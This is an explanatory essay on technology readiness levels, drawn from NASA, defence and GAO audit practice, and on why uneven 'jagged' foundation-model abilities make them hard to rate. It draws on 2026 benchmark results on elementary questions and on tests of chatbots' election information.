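# Maturity scales and AI systems with jagged capabilities

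## What readiness levels measure and what makes a system jagged

Technology readiness levels (TRLs) grade how far engineers have shown a technology to work. They run from level 1, where researchers have observed the basic principles, to level 9, where the finished system has done its job in real operation. NASA devised the scale for spacecraft, the US Department of Defense adopted it for weapons, and public research funders such as the European Union now use it to sort proposals. More recently, researchers have drawn up similar scales for AI, including foundation models, which are trained on broad data and usable for many tasks.

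Foundation models are hard to place on such a scale. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 does well on leaderboards for reasoning and programming, but it solved only 3.5% of the 85 visual tasks in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), which include counting tangled loops. Three people averaged 96.1%. Newer models still get simple questions wrong, though less often. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, got 97.8% right on a single try. Each question came with three close variants, and the model answered all four correctly on four tries in a row for only 92.4% of these sets.

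Two firms could give Fable 5 different TRLs. A software firm that relies on it every day could use its own records to argue for 9. A parts supplier that wants it to count components in photographs could hardly justify 4, because it has little evidence except failed laboratory tests.

### The nine levels

A NASA researcher drew up the first version of the scale, with seven levels, in 1974, and NASA formally defined the levels in 1989, according to the *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress. NASA expanded the scale to nine levels in the 1990s. The Department of Defense endorsed it in 2001, two years after GAO had linked immature technology to cost overruns and delays. The scale now has legal weight, because a major US weapons programme may not enter full development until an official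 certifies that its technology has been demonstrated under suitably realistic conditions.

The table summarizes the definitions in NASA's *Technology Readiness Assessment Best Practices Guide* and shows one technology, terrain relative navigation, moving up the scale. This technology lets a lander work out where it is by matching pictures it takes during its descent to images from orbit.

| TRL | What engineers have shown | Terrain relative navigation |
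|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles | 1989: a Mars mission study explores pinpoint landing |
| 2 | A concept and a possible application, on paper | 2004: researchers set out the concept and the performance they want |
| 3 | Proof of concept for the critical function | 2005: studies match features in descent images to orbital images |
| 4 | A rough working model in the laboratory | 2007: algorithms process data from a sounding rocket flight, offline |
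| 5 | A component in a relevant environment | 2013: a real-time prototype meets its processing-time requirement |
| 6 | A prototype system or subsystem in a relevant environment | 2015: the prototype runs on a crewed helicopter over varied scenes |
| 7 | A prototype in the operational environment | 2015: the prototype guides a rocket to two pinpoint landings |
| 8 | The finished system, qualified by test | 2020: the Mars 2020 version completes its flight-system tests |
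| 9 | The finished system in an actual mission | 2021: the rover lands on Mars with it |

These numbers form an ordinal scale, which means they only give an order. Terrain relative navigation took fifteen years to get from level 1 to level 2, but reached levels 6 and 7 in the same year. Most NASA technologies go straight from level 6 to level 8. Because the distance between levels isn't fixed, GAO lists separate methods for estimating how much work, money and time the next step will take.

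Averages go wrong for the same reason. Suppose one part of a system is at level 9 and another is at level 3. The mean is 6, but level 6 means that somebody tested a prototype under stressing conditions, and nobody did. The software firm and the parts supplier therefore cannot settle their disagreement over Fable 5 by averaging their ratings.

### How a team arrives at a number

The number comes out of a technology readiness assessment (TRA), a review of evidence that GAO divides into five steps:

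1. The programme manager or the developer drafts a plan that fixes the purpose, the scope and the TRL definitions. An independent team of experts then reviews the plan.
2. The team selects the critical technologies and records why it left the others out.
3. The team checks that the test article and the test conditions were good enough, and gives each critical technology a TRL on the strength of verified evidence.
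4. The team writes a report, which includes management's written response to the ratings.
5. Decision makers act on the report. Faced with an immature technology, they can switch to an alternative, pay for a plan to mature it, or revise the cost and schedule estimates.

Only technologies selected as critical receive a readiness level. A technology is critical if the system needs it to meet its requirements and it is either new or used in a new way by the programme. An aircraft needs its bolts, but ordinary bolts are not critical in this sense because engineers already know how they behave. In a product built around a foundation model, the model plainly qualifies, but it is less clear whether it counts as one critical technology or many, since the same network might, for example, read an invoice, add up the totals and write the covering letter.

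Levels 5 and 6 require tests in a relevant environment. The US Department of Defense's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guidebook* (2023) defines this as a test setting that simulates "both the most important and most stressing aspects of the operational environment". NASA defines it more narrowly, as the part of the operational environment that puts the new element at risk. One of NASA's examples is a space camera with two mirrors, where the distance between them must stay constant to within a fraction of a micrometre. The engineers build the mirrors and their supporting structure at full scale, then subject them to launch vibration and heat distortion. They can leave most orbital conditions out of the test because they know what threatens the mirrors.

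Assigning a level still takes judgement. The Department of Defense concedes that the definitions often fail to cover the case being assessed, and says the environment is perhaps the hardest characteristic to interpret. Level 7, for example, requires a demonstration in the operational environment, but the Mars technology earned that level through a test rocket's landing, six years before the technology reached Mars.

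### Readiness, capability and organisational maturity

"Maturity" can mean several things. Readiness scales, such as TRLs, grade how far a technology has been shown to work for a purpose. Capability scales, such as the proposed levels of artificial general intelligence, grade the difficulty or breadth of the tasks a system can do. Consultants and standards bodies also publish organisational maturity models, which grade whether a company has the staff, data and procedures to use AI well. Organisational maturity should not affect the rating of the system itself, because a company can have excellent procedures around a system that cannot do the job.

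Readiness is easy to confuse with capability, but a system can have a lot of one and little of the other. Pocket calculators can do very little, but their readiness is high because they have been used successfully for decades. A research system that has proved one hard theorem has great capability in that field, but low readiness for anyone who needs proofs on demand. The Department of Defense warns that TRLs do not measure whether a design is valid, and GAO adds that an assessment does not measure whether a system will meet its performance goals. A high TRL therefore means only that a system has a track record against a stated requirement, which may have been modest.

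### What "jagged" means

Hans Moravec remarked in 1988 that computers could excel at high-level reasoning while struggling with basic perception. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues applied the term "jagged" to this unevenness in AI in 2023, in research on knowledge workers. Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind made jaggedness measurable in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (2026). They define a model as jagged to the extent that its pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs from the typical human pattern.

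Morris and colleagues start with a human population, either ordinary adults or experts, and its average score μ and standard deviation σ on each task. A model that scores x on a task gets the value z = (x − μ)/σ, the number of standard deviations it is above or below the human average. They also condense the spread of these values into a single jaggedness index. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, scored 13.2 on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for strong school students. Entrants average 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5, so z is 1.99, which would put the model in about the top 3% of them. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, it scored 41% against a human average of 64.2%, so z is −1.02, which would put it in the bottom 16%. The two human groups are not alike, and Morris and colleagues offer the numbers only to illustrate the method. Gemini 3 Pro, the next model in the series,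 scored above the human average on the same puzzles.

People are also better at some tasks than others, which is why the baseline is a population rather than a person. Even a population has strengths and weaknesses, and a model that shared them would count as smooth. So would a model that trailed people by the same margin on every task. A model that beat people at everything, but by wildly different margins, would count as jagged. People also make mistakes on simple questions. Individual human raters missed about 9% of the original questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, even though the question writers chose them for being easy. Kelly and colleagues found that the kinds of question that gave people the most trouble tended to be easy for models, and vice versa.

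People are the useful comparison for ratings because readers use their experience of other people to guess at abilities that a rating doesn't cover. An employer who watches an applicant write good software does not check whether the applicant can count mugs. Morris and colleagues expect users to make the same inference about models and to overestimate the capability floor when they see high peaks. The capability floor is the level that the system reaches even in its weakest relevant ability.

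### What a readiness rating takes for granted

A TRL grades the evidence that a technology works. NASA's *Technology Assessment/Insertion*, an appendix to the agency's systems engineering handbook, describes a TRL as, at its most basic, a description of performance history. Assigning one means establishing "what was demonstrated and under what conditions it was demonstrated". Ability matters only because a technology that fails its tests does not reach the level. This does not require a technology to be good at everything or to improve everywhere at once, so the agencies' instructions do not support the objection that TRLs treat a technology as maturing evenly, with one number describing the whole.

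Assessors also expect the parts of a system to be at different levels. NASA has them fill in a table with a row for every system, subsystem and component, then rates the whole system at the level of its lowest element. GAO put the engine and rotor of the US Army's Comanche helicopter at level 5 at the start of the programme, and the helmet display and integrated avionics at level 3. The procedure works for a helicopter because engineers can list, test and replace these parts one at a time. But a foundation model's ability to program and its ability to count come from the same network, and no drawing shows which parts of the network produce each.

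The main difficulty comes from four other assumptions behind an assessment: that the technology is defined, that its use is defined, that the tests represent that use, and that evidence accumulates. Each can fail while the others hold, and jagged ability makes each failure more serious.

*A defined technology.* To reach level 8, engineers must test the final product in its final configuration. Drawings and a part number identify a helicopter engine, but a foundation model's name can stay in use after the model has been replaced. Kelly and colleagues left Gemini 3.5 Flash out of their comparison because requests for it were going to its successor, Gemini 3.6 Flash, by the time they ran their tests. Customers also use the model as part of a system that includes tools, checks and an interface. Morris and colleagues point out that tools such as code generators, calculators and search engines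 can alter performance substantially. A model that miscounts objects in images might count well if it could call an image-analysis program, but the rating would then apply to the model and program together.

*A defined use.* In NASA's example, a technology that has worked in low Earth orbit is at level 9 for an Earth-observation mission but may be at level 4 for a landing on Venus. Assessors therefore settle the mission requirements before they rate anything. GAO accepts that assessing a young technology for all its possible applications may be infeasible, but holds that nobody can rate it beyond the lowest levels without knowing the system and environment it will work in. Most technologies lack a defined use only during early research. A foundation model still lacks one after release, since its developer sells it for whatever uses customers think of. The question about Fable 5 therefore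 can't be answered until somebody names the job, and the answers for two jobs may differ widely.

*Tests that represent the use.* The Department of Defense wants confidence across the full range of intended uses, so a few demonstrations under favourable conditions are not enough. A team can either test the whole range or test the important uses and extend the results to the rest with accepted methods of analysis. Most programmes would find the second option cheaper, and it works when engineers have a theory of what is hard for the technology, as they do with heat and vibration for mirrors. For a jagged model, human intuition about difficulty is a poor substitute for such a theory, and the hardest condition may be a picture of coffee mugs. Results may not extend reliably even to similar questions, since a model's failure on one question in *Humanity's First Exam* only weakly predicted failure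 on that question's variants.

Readiness levels assume that evidence accumulates, with each level resting on the demonstrations below it. The agencies know that this evidence can also lapse. When a proven technology goes into a new design and a new environment, NASA lowers it from level 9 to level 5, at least until someone has assessed how large the changes are. Experts consulted by GAO said a rating stays valid for one to six months, depending on the type of technology and how fast it evolves. Foundation models fall at the short end of that range or below it. Kelly and colleagues finished writing their questions in late July 2026 and published their results in November, and 16 of the 18 models in their main comparison came out in between.

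## What auditors have found in readiness assessments

Readiness levels suit the hardware that NASA devised them for, but assessors still misrate military hardware in several ways. GAO has studied technology readiness since the late 1990s, and its cases help show which problems a more careful team would avoid and which would remain.

### Levels at the start and overruns later

GAO's main evidence that TRLs predict anything is a comparison of four products, published in 1999 and reprinted in its 2020 guide. For each product, the auditors recorded the TRLs of its main technologies when the programme began, and how far the product later overran its budget and schedule. The submunition in the table is a small weapon that finds armoured vehicles by sound and heat.

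| Product | TRLs at programme start | Cost growth | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche helicopter | Engine 5, rotor 5, infrared sensor 3, helmet display 3, integrated avionics 3 | 101% | 120% |
| Brilliant anti-armor submunition | Acoustic sensor 2, infrared seeker 3, warhead 3, inertial measurement unit 3, data processors 3 | 88% | 62% |
| Hughes HS-702 satellite | Solar cell array 6 | None | None |
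| Ford Jaguar car | Adaptive cruise control 8, voice-activated controls 8 | None | None |

The two products that began with technologies at technology readiness level (TRL) 6 or higher kept to their budgets and schedules, while the two that began at level 5 or lower far exceeded both. GAO concludes that TRLs "have proven to be reliable indicators" of relative maturity and later success.

Four products are too few to support that conclusion. GAO presents them as case studies, not as a random sample, and if two of the four were bound to overrun, they would be the two with the lowest ratings one time in six by chance. The two that overran were also weapons with five listed technologies each, while the other two were commercial products with one or two. Five new technologies are harder to fit together than one or two, whatever their levels. GAO says that immature technology was only one of many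 reasons for the Comanche's troubles, along with changes to the programme's scope, funding and pace. Of the two weapons, the submunition started at lower levels than the Comanche helicopter but overran by less.

The comparison is more useful as an illustration of a point that is plausible without it. Until engineers have built and tested a part, they can't be sure of its weight, power consumption or how long it will take to finish, so the designers of the surrounding parts have to work from guesses.

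An assessment can also change what a programme does. The Navy's P-8A patrol aircraft programme began in 2004 with four critical technologies, and a 2006 assessment found all four immature. In response, the programme revised all four and identified mature backups that would still meet the minimum requirements. The contract cost rose by $1.2 billion anyway, and GAO says nobody could predict how the original four would have affected it. It is therefore hard to give good assessments credit, because a programme that changes course in response to a warning avoids the overrun it was warned about.

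Readiness levels are also useful to people who don't build the technology, such as policymakers. In 2010 GAO found that the Department of Energy had no standard way of reporting the maturity of two key technologies for cutting carbon emissions from coal plants. Policymakers were deciding on climate policy at the time and could not tell how mature the technologies were or what further work the technologies would need.

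### Technologies that nobody rated

In a readiness assessment, the team rates only the technologies it lists as critical, so it can miss risks in the others. The Navy assessed the technologies of its Columbia-class submarines in 2015, as part of a plan to build 12 of them for $126 billion. In 2017 GAO compared that assessment with the criteria in its own guide and found that the Navy had not listed several critical technologies. The class still depended on technologies that needed more development and testing, including the nuclear reactor, the integrated power system and the missile compartment. The assessment would have understated the risk even if every level the Navy assigned was correct. Congress may therefore have lacked full information about the risk as it committed more and more money.

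Familiarity is one reason for such omissions. In 2002 GAO reviewed the Crusader, an artillery system the Army had begun developing in 1994, and found that the Army had overestimated the maturity of the system's critical technologies and had not identified all of them. The Department of Defense attributed the omissions partly to the Army's long experience with some of the technologies. Engineers who have worked with a component for decades tend not to think of it as new, even when they plan to use it in a new way.

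GAO's remedy is two lists of screening questions. The technical questions include whether the technology is new, whether it has been modified, and whether it will have to work in a different environment or beyond its demonstrated ability. The programme questions include whether it directly affects a functional requirement, and whether gaps in understanding it could affect cost, schedule or performance. A technology with at least one "yes" on each list is a candidate critical technology. Using these questions, a firm would flag a foundation model that it has used for years to draft letters and now wants to use to read engineering drawings, because it doesn't know the model well in that job.

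Listing too many critical technologies is also a mistake, because it draws money and attention away from the ones that need the most work. This makes it harder to decide whether to list a foundation model as one critical technology or many, since a single entry would cover untested abilities and a list of separate abilities has no obvious end.

### Immature technologies that went ahead

Sometimes a programme carries on even though everybody can see from its low ratings that the technology is immature. Future Combat Systems, the centrepiece of the Army's plan for a lighter and more agile force, consisted of 14 weapon systems and an information network. In March 2008 GAO reported that 42 of its 44 critical technologies were still immature. The programme was by then halfway through its schedule and budget, after five years and $12 billion. GAO attributes its cancellation in 2011 partly to immature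 technology, but also to the Army's acquisition strategy, the programme's cost and weak oversight.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) shows that the pattern has continued. It covers 104 of the Department of Defense's costliest programmes, which will cost more than $2.4 trillion to develop and buy. Some of them use the middle tier of acquisition, a fast route for prototypes and products that can be finished within five years. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programmes entered this route with immature technologies, some of which were only at level 3 or 4. The auditors count a technology as immature at level 6 or lower, but they accept level 6 for satellites because realistic tests in space are so difficult.

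Most of these programmes did not catch up. Eight are still on the fast route, and seven of those still have immature technologies. GAO found that two hypersonic missile programmes, Conventional Prompt Strike and the Hypersonic Attack Cruise Missile, had delayed their move to the next stage by at least a year. The programme to replace the B-52 bomber's engines has left the fast route, but now expects to provide its first usable capability 14 years after joining that route.

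As a contrast, GAO cites the F-15EX fighter, which entered with its critical technologies at level 7 or higher and reached full-rate production within five years. But the F-15EX is a new version of an aircraft in service since the 1970s, so its developers had an easier job than those of a hypersonic missile and would probably have finished sooner under any rating system. The 18 programmes are stronger evidence about how the department makes decisions than about how well TRLs predict delay.

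The count of 18 may also be too low. GAO found that 11 programmes had started on the fast route since 2018 without identifying any critical technologies or planning to do so later, and a programme that hasn't identified its critical technologies can't report low levels for them. The Army did identify critical technologies for the XM30, an infantry fighting vehicle, but only seven years after putting it on the fast route in 2018. Two of the 16 it identified, the high-voltage batteries and a starter motor generator, were immature. By then the vehicle had completed its critical design review, and GAO warns that finding immature technologies so late increases the risk of a redesign.

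The auditors blame the wording of the department's policy. It reserves the fast route for capabilities mature enough to prototype or field within five years, and says the route is not meant for programmes that mainly develop technology. But it also lets programmes use the route to speed up "capability maturation", and it doesn't specify a maturity level. Programmes have generally entered with technologies at about level 5 or lower and expected to finish on time. GAO therefore recommended that programmes meant to deliver quickly start with only mature technologies or develop immature ones separately. The Department of Defense agreed.

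A firm entry rule would close the loophole, but it would also give a manager whose programme is one level short a reason to argue for a 7, or to decide that the technology was not critical after all. The ratings would therefore have to come from people who gain nothing from the result.

Mature technologies do not guarantee that a programme will run on time. Nine of the ten critical technologies in the Army's Precision Strike Missile are mature, but its full-rate production decision still slipped by six months after failures in operational testing. Conversely, GAO lists three immature technologies in the Army's Mid-Range Capability, a missile launcher used to sink a cargo vessel during an exercise in July 2025. The launcher fires missiles that the Navy already uses, and the immature technologies are upgrades to its communications, computing hardware and operations centre. Because the launcher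 works without these upgrades, their low maturity levels are little indication of its own readiness.

### Optimism and disagreement

GAO calls optimism "pervasive" in acquisition programmes. Managers may examine some technologies less closely because they believe they can succeed by applying lessons from earlier programmes. They may also accept an immature technology because its promised performance attracts funding. Contractors have the most reason to be optimistic just before the government awards a contract.

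The remedy is more testing, though the results can be unwelcome. When the Departments of Defense and Commerce committed to building a new generation of polar-orbiting weather satellites, only one of the 14 critical technologies was mature. GAO reported in 2006 that further verification tests by the contractor had shown another to be less mature than previously thought. Its earlier rating had gone further than the evidence, since the technology itself had presumably not got worse.

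Raters can also disagree about the same equipment. Raytheon and Lockheed Martin are each developing a short-range missile to replace the Stinger under the third increment of the Army's Maneuver Short Range Air Defense (M-SHORAD) programme. The programme office assessed all the critical technologies itself and concluded that some were less mature than the contractors had reported. It considers none of them fully mature. Officials told GAO they were not certain why the ratings differed, but suggested that the contractors might be reading the definitions less strictly.

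That charitable explanation may be right. But the Army plans to choose only one of the two companies, after an operational assessment in 2027, so both also have a commercial reason to rate themselves highly. GAO does not report how many technologies were in dispute or by how many levels, so we can't tell whether the ratings differed because of how people used the terms or because of commercial interest. Even a one-level difference would matter, because GAO has found that moving up a single level can take several years. The Army plans to start production in the second quarter of fiscal year 2028, two quarters before it expects all the technologies to be mature.

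The two explanations call for different remedies. To address the conflict of interest, GAO recommends an independent team of three to five experts, usually from outside the programme. Terms such as "relevant environment" often mean different things to different organisations, so even an independent team needs to agree with the programme manager in advance on definitions and on what evidence will count.

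Some agencies use TRL calculators, standard questionnaires that produce a level from the answers. Among the experts GAO consulted, some said that calculators make ratings repeatable and technologies easier to compare, while others feared that box-ticking would replace judgement. Both can be right, because if a questionnaire omits a condition under which the technology fails, every rater will agree on a level that is too high.

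Foundation models add another source of disagreement: the raters' choice of tasks. The M-SHORAD raters were looking at the same missile parts, but two honest raters of a jagged model could agree on every definition and still assign different levels because they chose different tasks from the same job.

### Software and AI

In its 2020 guide, GAO says that people have not always understood what software has to demonstrate at each of the nine levels, and that better descriptions of the evidence would help. The guide distinguishes software embedded in hardware from stand-alone software. Assessors can judge embedded software by watching the hardware. If a missile keeps hitting its target, its guidance code probably works. The hardware also limits the demands on the code. Stand-alone software has fewer such limits, and assessors have nothing physical to observe.

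Software faults may show up late when evaluators rely on watching the machine. The Navy's extended-range anti-radar missile, the AARGM-ER, was already behind schedule when a software problem caused it to fail a flight test in February 2025. According to GAO, the programme office had no access to software metrics that could have revealed such problems sooner. Officials now expect the missile to reach initial operational capability more than two years late.

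The guide also describes several gaps in how agencies apply the scale to software. They define new software inconsistently, so assessors may not recognise a technology as critical. Old code or a modified commercial product can in effect be new when it is put to a different use. Agencies also lack guidance for technologies that developers start in one software increment and finish in a later one. GAO advises putting a software engineer on the team and deciding beforehand what evidence each level requires.

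This would be hard for a foundation model, judging by the guide's list of suitable evidence. At level 4, one option for software is a stand-alone prototype that processes "fully representative data sets". A team could assemble such a set for a payroll program, which accepts only certain kinds of input, but a general-purpose chatbot accepts almost anything people can type or photograph. GAO also wants enough consistent repetitions for statistical significance, but repeated success at one task, such as reading invoices, doesn't show that the model can do other tasks.

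Federal agencies are already buying AI before these questions are settled. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) is based on 13 acquisitions at four agencies and interviews at those agencies and the Department of Commerce. The auditors chose the 13 for variety, so the results do not represent federal purchasing as a whole. The systems include computer vision and older kinds of machine learning as well as chatbots. In describing how agencies evaluate AI, the auditors discuss contract requirements, performance tests and monitoring, but not readiness levels.

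All five agencies said they had trouble defining requirements. Because the Department of Defense wanted new capabilities as quickly as possible, it at first funded Maven, an AI programme now at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, without well-defined requirements. Officials later told GAO that they could not hold vendors accountable for their weekly deliverables, and they are now adding performance requirements before they award more contracts. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole government, acquired maintenance-tracking software and received a customer-service chatbot that the vendor had offered as an extra. GSA had no requirement to judge the chatbot against.

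Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs also said that a shortage of technical experts had made it hard to set criteria for choosing a vendor for a system that supports benefits decisions. An independent readiness team would have to draw on the same scarce experts.

Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology told GAO that well-defined, universal tests for AI do not exist yet because AI services are so varied and complex. GSA runs a platform that gives agencies access to several generative models. It regularly tests leading models' performance and compares the results over time, partly to find out whether new versions justify their often much higher prices. This is a sensible way to compare models for purchase, but a model can do better than its predecessor on every test and still be unready for a particular agency's work.

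The April 2025 guidance from the White House's Office of Management and Budget comes closer to a readiness assessment. It directs agencies to test AI before they award a contract and to keep monitoring it afterwards. As GAO describes it, agencies that run independent evaluations should use data that the vendor cannot see and that resembles the data in use as closely as possible. This is much like testing in a relevant environment, but it does not require the most stressing conditions. A sample of ordinary cases may contain hardly any of the inputs on which a jagged model fails.

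Even agencies that want to test an AI tool may find that their contracts do not let them require it. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used an existing contract to buy an AI tool that helps communities write disaster plans, because a new contract would have taken too long. As a result, it could not require the vendor to run tests after the award to improve the tool.

The most serious gap is in record-keeping. GAO found that none of the four agencies was systematically collecting lessons from its AI purchases. It recommended that all four start, and they agreed. The 1999 comparison was small, but auditors could make it because they had both early ratings and later results. Nobody can make even that small a comparison for AI until agencies record what they knew about a system when they bought it and how it then performed.

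### Faults of use and faults of the scale

Several of these failures would have happened with any scale. The managers of Future Combat Systems, and of most of the programmes that took the fast route with technologies at level 3, 4 or 5, needed a rule or a superior to stop them, not a better measure of maturity. The Columbia and Crusader omissions were also failures in how the scale was used, since GAO's screening questions already cover familiar technologies in new roles. Optimism is harder to eliminate, but independent raters and verified evidence reduce it.

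Raters disagree partly because the scale's definitions use general terms that each rater must interpret. They are general because they have to cover submarines, satellites and waste-treatment plants. Several agencies have written narrower definitions for their own fields, but this makes a level 6 in one field harder to compare with a level 6 in another.

The problem is more fundamental for stand-alone software, because the levels are based on how realistic the test setting is. Testing an engine on an aircraft instead of a bench reveals something new because it exposes the engine to vibration, cold and thin air. But a foundation model may run on the same machine in an office as in a laboratory. The difference is in what people ask it to do, which the scale's levels don't account for.

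Careful raters could still try to choose the right tasks, but they would be relying on human intuition about what is hard. If a model has to interpret engineering drawings and count the bolts in them, raters would probably worry about the interpretation. A team could follow every step of the guide and test the interpretation thoroughly without thinking to check the counting.

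## How uneven the abilities of foundation models are

The risk of not testing a model on simple tasks depends on how often capable models fail at them. Kelly and colleagues measured this directly in *Humanity's First Exam*.

### What the elementary questions are

Kelly and colleagues began with social-media posts showing leading models making silly mistakes. They grouped such mistakes under 23 narrow abilities, including counting objects, putting a list in order and noticing that an event never happened, and wrote new questions for each. A question had to be easy to explain, solvable with common sense or ordinary eyesight, and embarrassing for a model to get wrong. At least one of five models also had to get it wrong at least once in four tries.

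They then wrote variants of each question that kept the task but changed surface details. One question shows a sentence in coloured letters and asks for the colour of the second letter in every word. A variant shows a neon sign and asks about the third letter.

Kelly and colleagues had four people try each original question with pen and paper, and kept only the questions that at least three of the four solved. After more checks for ambiguity, they had 136 sets of four questions, or 544 in all. A visual question typically took a person about a minute. The models could not search the web or run code.

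### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Most benchmarks report how often a model is right on a single try. Kelly and colleagues had each model answer every question six times, so they could estimate two more numbers. Pass@4 is the chance that at least one of four tries is right, and pass^4 is the chance that all four are right. If a model gives c right answers out of six, then

pass@4 = 1 − C(6 − c, 4) / C(6, 4)

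pass^4 = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a, and is zero when b is larger than a. There are 15 ways to choose four answers out of six. A model with five right answers has a pass@4 of 100%, but a pass^4 of only 5/15, or 33%. With three right answers, its pass@4 is still 100% and its pass^4 is zero.

Whether pass@4 or pass^4 matters more depends on whether the answers are checked. A mathematician with a proof checker can let a model try many times and keep a proof that passes, so pass@4 is a fair guide. A firm that uses a model to read thousands of invoices without checking the results needs one with a high pass^4.

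The last column of the table gives an even stricter score, which is the chance that a model answers each of the four questions in a set correctly all four times, for 16 right answers in a row.

| Model | Single try | Pass@4 | Pass^4 | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
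| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.1% | 91.9% | 81.7% | 56.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

Small error rates compound. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try, but by 29.4 points when all 16 answers have to be right.

Astra's errors are concentrated in a few questions. It got about 2% of the questions wrong nearly every time, and almost all the others right every time. As a result, it got 16 answers in a row right 92.4% of the time, whereas a model that was right 97.8% of the time and made errors at random would do so about 70% of the time. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite is far less consistent, with a gap of 31 points between its pass@4 and its pass^4, compared with 0.4 for Astra. A tester could find most of Astra's weak questions with one try each, provided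 the tester thought of asking them, but finding Flash-Lite's would take repeated tries.

Kelly and colleagues emphasise a wider gap, the chance of getting at least one answer right out of 16 minus the score for getting all 16 right. This gap is 7.6 points for Astra and 80.1 for Flash-Lite. But one right answer in 16 is weak evidence that a model has an ability, so the gap on individual questions is probably a better guide to how often a model fails at something it can do.

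### What the models get wrong

About three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading an image. Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 label the causes, and a second model's labels matched in 84% of cases. The most common causes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). More than half of the miscounts were near misses. Partly hidden objects, such as keys bunched together on a ring, were a recurring problem. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or answered the familiar version of a question that had been altered, such as a well-known riddle in which the question writers had changed a key condition.

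More reasoning can improve a model's abilities unevenly. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its score for 16 right answers rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones.

People had trouble with different questions than the models did. The human raters did best on visual questions (84% correct) and worst on mathematical and symbolic ones (76%). The models scored 83% on the visual questions and 98% on the mathematical and symbolic ones. Only the order of the categories can be compared between raters and models, because the raters' figures include questions that Kelly and colleagues later removed. Across 19 narrower categories, human and model accuracy were negatively correlated (−0.64).

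The question writers were poor judges of how hard a question would be for the models, even within a set of four versions. They meant the four to be equally hard, but when one of the 12 best models had trouble with a set, it was usually with only one version. In one set about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. Together, the 18 models got that version wrong in 78 of 108 tries but made only 11 errors on the other three combined. Human reviewers had approved all four as versions of the same task.

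These scores overstate how often models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues only included questions that at least one model had failed. On a single try across the full set, 12 of the 18 models scored higher than the 90.8% that the raters scored on the original questions. Kelly and colleagues did not ask people to answer all four versions four times each, so there is no human figure for the last column of the table. On a single try, the best models differ from people more in which questions they miss than in how many they miss.

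### Expert results and plain failures in the same months

Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes FrontierMath as a set of 300 mathematics questions, ranging from upper-undergraduate level to problems that challenge even Fields Medallists. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the test, gave eight teams of strong students and specialists 4.5 hours and internet access to solve 23 of the questions. The average team did worse than o4-mini, an OpenAI model now well out of date. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) puts AI's score on FrontierMath at 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

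The best score by a foundation model on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, is therefore close to the best single-try score on easy questions about coffee mugs and neon signs. Most of the people who answered the easy questions would presumably score close to zero on FrontierMath.

Chatbots did worse that autumn at telling Americans how to vote. McQue's NPR story *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports the results of a consultancy's test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. In 5.9% of answers, the error could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline, according to a summary of the story in Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026).

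Other tests that autumn also found many errors. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported in September that nearly a third of chatbots' voting answers were incomplete or outdated. Because that figure includes incomplete answers, October's lower figure is not evidence of improvement. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), in the Washington Post, analysed more than 3,000 guides that six chatbots wrote for addresses across the country. The chatbots failed 48% of the time to say which congressional district an address was in, and ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist.

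The 94% in mathematics is a peak, while the 14% on voting questions is an average over seven products, including two features of Google's search engine, so the two figures are not scores of one model. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to one in three voting questions and ChatGPT to one in ten, and the researchers found that accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, though the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web interface.

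The two tasks also differ in that a mathematical question contains what the model needs to solve it, while a registration deadline has to come from a current and correct source. The nonprofit's own release, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026), reports 1,571,181 citations in 151,872 answers, about ten per answer, so the chatbots were not short of sources. Schaul and Duncan traced many errors to websites that were themselves wrong and appeared to be partly AI-written. Some of these failures may therefore have little to do with the model's ability to reason, but they still count against a chatbot's readiness for voters, who use the whole system and not just the model.

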